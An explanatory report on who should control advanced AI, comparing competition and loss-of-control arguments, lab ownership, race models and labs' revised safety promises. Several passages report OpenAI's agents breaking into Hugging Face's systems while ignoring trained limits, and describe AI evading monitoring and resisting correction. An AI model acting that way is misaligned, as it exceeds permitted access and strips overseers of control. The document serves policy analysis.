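# Who should control advanced AI: the arguments from competition and from loss of control

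## The question and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026, leaders of the main artificial intelligence (AI) companies publicly described a choice that is central to the debate over who should control advanced AI. A company can slow down and risk falling behind, or press on and risk losing control of what it builds (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a slower pace, and that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours. A few days earlier, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had concluded that the United States cannot pause because China will not.

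Two worries lie behind this choice. One is that competition makes developers careless, and the other is that sufficiently capable systems may escape human control whoever builds them. People often raise both together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, objected both to a race between two companies and to what they were racing to build. But the worries are distinct, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

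Both arguments concern the systems built by frontier labs, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and OpenAI's, according to Axios, is AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, which excludes unpaid work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. A system could be dangerous before it reaches either threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), points out in *An Alien Mind* that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, so long as it surpasses enough of them.

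### The argument from competition

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers to trade safety for speed because falling behind would hurt them. Someone who thinks this pressure is the main problem would argue roughly that careful testing takes time and money, so a rival that does less of it releases its model sooner, wins the customers and can pay for the next, larger training run. Every developer might prefer that all of them took longer, but none gains by doing so alone. On this view, one company's good intentions are not enough, and there must be either fewer competitors or rules that bind them all.

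When Amodei (2026) writes of a "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he means a race between companies. Bessent describes a race between states. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "nothing else matters". This claim is much stronger than saying that losing would be harmful. It makes sense only if the winner gets something like a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Whether such a lead is possible matters because a government that expects permanent subordination will accept almost any risk to avoid it, whereas a company that stands to lose some market share can take a few extra months for testing.

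### The argument from loss of control

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal it was given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broader principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment is harder because principles learned in training may not carry over to new situations. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits they had been trained to follow in other settings.

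According to the argument from loss of control, developers grow these systems more than they design them, by repeating a simple optimisation step on vast amounts of computing power, and nobody can fully describe what results. So nobody can be sure how a system will act in circumstances unlike its training, which it meets more often as it becomes more capable. A system with the wrong aims and enough ability could evade monitoring and resist correction. This risk doesn't depend on who built the system or whether they had rivals, so the argument's conclusion is that nobody should build such a system until they can show that it will stay under control.

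In its plainest sense, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, contain or shut down AI systems. Researchers set different thresholds for it. For *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), it is enough that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set a far higher threshold in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with guidance from more than a hundred experts. Under their definition, nobody controls the AI systems any more, and people could get control back only at enormous cost, if at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people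 can lose control without any AI gaining it if there is enough disruption.

Loss of control can be active or passive, a distinction that comes from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people voluntarily hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* studies only the active form. The worries about competition and loss of control overlap in the passive form, since less competition should make it less likely. But less competition does not make a misaligned system any better aligned.

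The argument is urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. AI can do more or less of this research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents at OpenAI had taken over much of the work of troubleshooting researchers' problems. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The fear is about what happens as people intervene less. Amodei thinks the process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He proposes pacing, which means continuing to train systems but deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

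Two hypothetical cases show how the arguments differ. If there were only one developer in the world, with no prospect of another, the argument from competition would no longer apply, but the argument from loss of control would be unaffected. If someone published a reliable but slow and expensive method of alignment, the argument from loss of control would lose most of its force, but the argument from competition would remain strong because a hurried lab might skip the method.

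### Four questions that proposals run together

Proposals about who should control AI tend to answer several questions at once: how many developers there should be, who owns them, what purpose they must serve, and who outside them can overrule them. Answering one does not settle the others. For instance, a single project could belong to a state or to shareholders, and a company may have an admirable purpose that nobody outside it can enforce.

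Concentrated governance means that one project, or very few people, decide how to build and use the most capable AI. Merging all the labs would be the obvious way to concentrate governance, but half a dozen companies that each answer to one or two people already come fairly close, because few people make the decisions even though there are several developers.

Ownership needs similar care, because a claim on a company's profits does not always come with an equal say in its decisions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Anthropic share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no right to any profit. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. Public investors split the other 49.9% of the vote, and Amazon and Google hold shares without votes. The OpenAI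 Foundation, a nonprofit, owns less than a quarter of OpenAI but appoints and can remove all of its directors.

A mission-bound lab is a developer whose legal structure is meant to put a stated public purpose ahead of profit. In the United States it is usually a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit but need not put that benefit first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer its shares to the public, the company must weigh its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom its conduct materially affects, and its specific purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves a lot of room to decide how much each should count. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule on safety and security when it restructured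 in 2025. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general announced that on these matters OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

A publicly accountable lab is a developer that answers to a government, regulator or public owner with power to overrule it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have private bodies that look a little like this. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts this among the critical responsibilities that the nonprofit kept. The Foundation's independence from the company is less clear. Transformer noted that the two boards were virtually identical. The Foundation also held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at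 the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so halting a lucrative model could cost the Foundation a great deal of money.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. Amodei has also promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. They are a different kind of check because they can inspect and report but cannot forbid anything.

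Governments could overrule any of these companies by passing a law, but they mostly had not done so when Bengio and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2026. Most efforts to manage the risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. One was the European Union, where the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted. In the United States, Anthropic's head of public policy was still asking in September for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

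### The main developers in late 2026

The field currently has several developers, in two countries. The main developers differ a good deal on the other questions.

| Developer | Who owns it | What purpose binds it | Who outside can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, with just under a quarter each; employees and other investors hold the rest | Public benefit corporation: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The Foundation, whose board largely overlaps with the company's |
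| Anthropic | Public shareholders, founders, employees and business partners; the founders' special share has 50.1% of the vote | Public benefit corporation: responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, up to a point |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | An ordinary company's | No special body; general law |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, a listed company under Elon Musk | An ordinary company's | No special body; general law |
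| Meta | Public shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | An ordinary company's | No special body; general law |
| Leading Chinese labs, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | Private-sector companies, some of them listed | An ordinary company's | The Chinese state, which vets chatbots before public release |

Stock markets play a larger part in this than they did a year ago. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, when it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The last column has the least in it. Chinese developers come closest to the definition of a publicly accountable lab, although a lab can answer to a state without answering to the people that state governs.

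### Why the arguments do not pick an arrangement

Someone who accepts the argument from competition might want a single project, which removes the rivals, an agreement among the rivals, or a regulator that holds them all to the same minimum. Amodei long preferred that a careful company succeed commercially and so get the others to compete on safety. Bessent also starts from the premise of a race and concludes that there should be no pause.

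The argument from loss of control can also support very different conclusions. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards as a condition of further development, but the possible enforcers he names differ widely: independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In the same essay he says that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, so the same worry gives him reason both to slow down and to hurry. Readers also interpreted Amodei's proposals in very different ways. He asked for outside evaluators and for coordination, first among democracies and then with authoritarian governments. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), saw the essay as a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

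Both arguments need further premises before they support a particular arrangement for controlling AI, and the real disagreement is often about those premises. A single project makes people safer only if it stays careful once it has no rivals and can keep new rivals from starting up elsewhere. The case for putting a careful company in the lead assumes that care reduces the danger enough to matter, which fits poorly with the claim that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it. A slowdown requires a way to check that everyone is complying and a use for the extra time. Public control requires officials who understand the technology and cannot take it over for themselves.

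That last condition also applies to private control. Pachocki expects that a few people operating a large computer will be able to do what once took thousands of experts, and he lists extreme concentration of power among the things to prevent. An arrangement that removes rivals for safety reasons further concentrates power in those who remain.

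## How competition can lower safety: the formal models

Game theorists and economists have built models to answer two questions that the argument from competition leaves open: how much care rivals give up under pressure from one another, and whether this depends on the number of rivals, how far apart they are in the race or how badly each wants to win. The models show which assumptions are needed to conclude that competition lowers safety, but they cannot show that AI labs really behave this way.

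The standard formal model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a short technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Writers on AI races still rely on it. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it alongside a warning that competition could lead programmers to loosen restraints.

### Two teams and a lead

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

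A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for "enmity", which is how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the second team stays behind as long as

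*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader settles on a level of care *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), because taking more would lose it the race and taking less would add risk without any benefit.

If the lead is 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader can choose at most *s* = 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* = 0.4, it can choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The rival then chooses *s* = 0.3, which makes its score equal to the leader's. It has no reason to go lower, because overtaking would give it a 0.3 chance of success and losing is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6). Once *e* drops to 0.2, the leader can choose total safety.

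In the model, the same technology and the same lead can produce an 80% chance of disaster or none at all, depending on *e*, how much the teams mind losing to each other. Bessent's view of what a Chinese lead would mean amounts to setting *e* close to 1. Although no team in the model is reckless by temperament, the leader can't take as much care as it would like, because the second team would then pass it with an even more dangerous system.

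### Why more teams mean smaller leads

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. If µ is 1, the capabilities of *n* teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces that are equally long on average. The expected gap between the top two teams is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third for two teams, a sixth for five and an eleventh for ten. At *e* = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five.

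This result is the formal basis of the case for fewer developers, including the proposals for a single project. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But the result holds on average, so not every merger would help. Only the gap between the top two teams affects the leader's choice, so closing a distant fifth lab would change nothing. Merging the second and third labs could even do harm if their pooled talent brought them closer to the leader.

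The model also favors monopoly by assuming that any team willing to go slower can achieve complete safety. A team without rivals therefore chooses *s* = 1 and faces no danger. People who accept the argument from loss of control deny that anyone can achieve complete safety yet. If the best available methods reached only *s* = 0.7, a single careful developer would still face a 30% chance of disaster.

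The maximum µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, the danger is lower because teams tend to be far apart in capability, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, since it mostly depends on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which skimping on safety gains little.

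### What rivals know about each other

The paper's most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
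|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a one-in-*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety improves a team's chance slightly but adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, the added risk outweighs the gain. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if it is weak, since it probably won't win otherwise, and stay safe if it is strong. The winner is then dangerous only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they both are, which happens more often than every team being weak.

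The ranking of the last two columns depends on the parameters. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the formulas give a 78% chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk, even though this model underlies the case for fewer developers. With private capabilities, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak.

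In the models so far, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call the strength of this link decisiveness. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model reduces to the formula min(1, Δ/*e*). As it shrinks, cutting corners improves the odds less, and both sides usually take more care. Public knowledge of capabilities also becomes safer than private knowledge, because each side can see when it is too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile. In their main example, this happens once decisiveness falls to the point where a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Advice about secrecy therefore depends on how reliably a small lead results in victory, which nobody knows for AI.

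Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which the losing side's tests can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each side's precautions slow only that side but protect both.

### Labs that divide their resources

Frontier labs decide how much of their computing power and staff to devote to going faster; they do not literally trade away capability for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this decision. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. The case against many competitors therefore also holds in a quite different model that does not rely on random gaps between teams.

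They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. If both countries would be ruined no matter which one caused it, that prospect gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

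The same cutoff complicates proposals to ration computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk above the cutoff but lowers it below, where firms can spend on safety as well. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with only a few firms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of the effect. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Going faster improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Each lab considers only its own expected loss from the risk it adds, not the losses of the other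 labs.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. With *N* labs, the required reduction is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize (half), and *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5). For three labs, this is about 8.3% for each month of delay. Under a rule binding all three, a 0.25% reduction would be enough. No lab acting alone would therefore accept a month's delay that gave a 5% reduction, even though this is twenty times what the labs would require jointly.

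| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| One common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *κ* so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so the finding that labs race hard partly reflects that choice. Gan also assumes that, at a given pace, the industry's total danger stays the same as more labs join. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may respond by doing less research, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan computes, from one lab to five.

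The two models disagree somewhat about how rivals respond to restraint by a single company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company credibly commits to restraint. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. Rivals barely react to a small slowdown, and when one lab adopts the pace that would suit them all, they slow only partway to that pace. A careful company would gain much less by acting alone than by getting a rule that binds everyone.

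Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because they consider teams that learn only how good their rivals are, while Gan's labs also learn everything their rivals have discovered. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign competitors.

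### Developers that can wait

*Racing to the precipice* models the race as happening all at once, so no team can learn by waiting. Yet lost time may be the main harm of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a hurried developer has less time for safety research at each level of capability and makes less use of the systems at that level to help with it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft about races between states, models two sides that gain knowledge over time. Each can deploy the technology now, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller gap always makes the leader less safe when capabilities are public. In the draft, that still holds if enmity is moderate or the laggard is far too weak to win. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance, the most dangerous moment comes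 while it is still behind, because it can win only by gambling on technology that it doesn't understand well. Once it catches up, it can compete with a version that it understands. By this reasoning, helping the weaker side could sometimes reduce the danger.

Their other surprising result is that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can when each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, and they hold back when the chance is above about 20%. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore end their restraint and make a disaster more likely. Larger improvements do help, and so do small ones when the states were already deploying the most powerful version they could.

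Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

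If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both keep to the threshold. When the hazard from racing is lower than this extra growth, only racing lasts as an equilibrium. When the hazard is higher than what a firm would give up by slowing down alone, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing breaks down. Between these two levels, either pattern can persist. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 2 to its profit growth, its rival's progress subtracts 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Then firms race if the hazard is below 0.5, can keep to the threshold if it is above 1, and may do either in between. In that middle range, both firms would be better off keeping to the threshold, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down.

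Greater danger thus makes cooperation easier, which is hopeful for anyone who thinks the risks are large. But the firms have to recognize the danger, and two firms that wrongly think the hazard is small will race. They also need to start near the threshold. If safety research is already far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise produce restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about whether information helps. They consider firms that hide new systems until deployment, as labs partly do. The longer a system stays hidden, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival notices, and at intermediate levels of danger pacing survives only if this delay is short. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, there is no later round in which to retaliate, so a team can use information only to judge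 whether cutting corners would benefit it. When the game continues, rivals can also use information to catch a cheat and start racing again, and fear of that can keep everyone slow.

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) models a different basis for cooperation. Developers share knowledge that becomes more valuable as more of them join, and auditors look for violations. The result calls for caution because Young only sketches the proof, which relies on a theorem about perfect monitoring even though the audits in the model miss one violation in five.

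### When the careless developer pays

In the models above, a disaster harms everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, began a different line of work. In its model, only the player who skips safety precautions bears the risk. Players move through many rounds of development and in each one follow precautions or ignore them. Ignoring them is faster, but the player may suffer a setback and lose what it has earned. This risk grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped precautions. The model also has successful strategies spread through a population, instead of having players calculate an ideal one.

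In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of this game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

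The best predictor of whether people played unsafe was their opponent's previous move. They were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent just had. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made people significantly more cautious in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113), and the researchers turned to these questions only after their original predictions had failed. Still, the experiment suggests that carelessness can spread by imitation, which a model cannot capture if its players choose only once and at the same time.

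Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated how strategies spread. With strong selection, players who always ignore precautions dominate when the maximum risk is low. At the middle risk level, the winners start out unsafe and then respond to what the opponent does. At the highest level, the winners start out safe and respond in the same way. So a large enough private risk can lead players in a race to act more safely, at least if they gradually learn which strategies succeed.

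### What the models leave out

Liability would make a shared disaster more like the private setback in Han's models. Suppose that in the two-team race, a team that causes a disaster pays a penalty *L* that the other team does not. The second team then stays behind as long as *s* ≤ (Δ + *L*(1 + Δ))/(*e* + *L*). With a lead of 0.2, *e* = 1 and a penalty half as large as the value of success, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.53. Tan likewise finds that private liability makes unsafe deployment less attractive. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there may be no court to make it pay. Liability should therefore work best against harms well short of catastrophe.

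Customers are missing from most of these models too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up to Han's first model, includes a chance that outsiders expose an unsafe developer, after which nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. In Gan's model, a lab gains nothing it cares about from serving customers, which exaggerates the appeal of research. Real customers punish some kinds of carelessness. A business will drop a model that leaks its data or ignores instructions, but it is much less likely to notice that a lab hasn't checked whether its next system would resist correction.

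Most of the models also have no regulator. In those that do, the effect on safety depends heavily on what the regulator controls. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs undo part of the benefit by also raising the share they devote to research from 50% to 75%, which leaves less for their customers. The rule on research speed reduces the risk far more, though Gan assumes that everyone obeys it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can also help in some markets, because private firms respond by taking more care.

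Finally, nearly all the models treat disaster as all-or-nothing. Armstrong and colleagues allow only complete success or complete failure, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the harm was limited, and everyone involved could react to it. An accident of that size may show rivals and regulators which precautions were missing, and firms that underestimated the danger may raise their estimates. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, those higher estimates could move firms from a race into the range where pacing is possible. Tan expects such warnings to fail, because they leave the winner's prize as large as before.

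## What competition has done to the labs' conduct

The models imply that a developer with close rivals takes less care than it would alone. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can observe the same lab without its rivals. The available evidence is what the labs promised about safety, how and why they changed those promises, and what they did when caution meant giving something up.

By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Their view carries some weight because they see how their employers make decisions. But competition is also a convenient explanation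 for a company, because it lets the company shift responsibility for a risky decision to someone else.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The labs make their main written promises in safety frameworks, voluntary documents that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a lab will put in place when its models reach them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. Safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

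In the same document, OpenAI says that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer, with evidence. OpenAI argues that a reckless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the clause among the changes to the earlier framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

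The conditions are weaker than they look. Staying more protective than a careless rival requires very little. In the two-team race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is always more careful than its rival but can still be very likely to cause a disaster. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but it gets easier to meet as rivals behave worse. Once one widely available model can help a terrorist make a known pathogen, a second such model adds little risk, and every lab can argue this about its own model.

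OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The conditions in the clause do not apply to these decisions.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, a research organisation, compares the policy's versions. The comparison and Anthropic's texts show that the company's promises have become steadily more dependent on what its rivals do.

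| Version in force from | If Anthropic's own safeguards fell short | If a rival was careless |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause development and deployment | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Pause development and deployment | Might lower its safeguards if the rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
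| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Keeps only to its own, lower standard, unless it has a clear lead |
| April 2026 | Would "strongly consider pausing" | As in February |

In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model was approaching capabilities that required stricter security and that security was not ready. A footnote contained the exception for careless rivals, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic used the exception, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore conditional, but Williams and Freund note that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

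In February 2026 Anthropic divided its measures into those it would take regardless of what others did and those it recommended for the whole industry but would not commit to following alone. The recommendations include security roughly strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if a careful developer paused while others went ahead. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

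Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected rivals to undercut it, though none had yet done so. The leader in the two-team race also cuts its safety because it expects its rival to undercut it.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to delay its models in two situations that depend on competitors. Both commitments apply only to models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would meet this definition only if AI progress sped up, not if AI tools merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

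If Anthropic clearly gets such a model before anyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it still has a significant lead. This commitment resembles *s* = Δ/*e*, in which the size of the lead limits the leader's care. If every rival with such a model can make the same strong argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their level of protection. Neither commitment covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries people who accept the argument from competition. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

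Competition explains only part of the revision. Anthropic (2026) also blamed inconclusive tests and a political climate hostile to regulation. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. A longer laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high, and more powerful models are out before such studies finish. Some of the safeguards that the old policy implied may also be beyond any single company. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the highest level of security for a model is "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would face the same obstacle but could wait until someone had overcome it.

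Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic kept all its safeguards and began to publish regular Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks its decisions to proceed are justified and cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they point out that the company largely evaluates its own work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz likewise thinks that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" but gives it credit for saying so openly.

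### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in three months, so competition has not made it impossible for a lab to stop alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company froze some research projects and restarted them one by one under tighter controls. On 18 August, it said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

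OpenAI's August measures mainly affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

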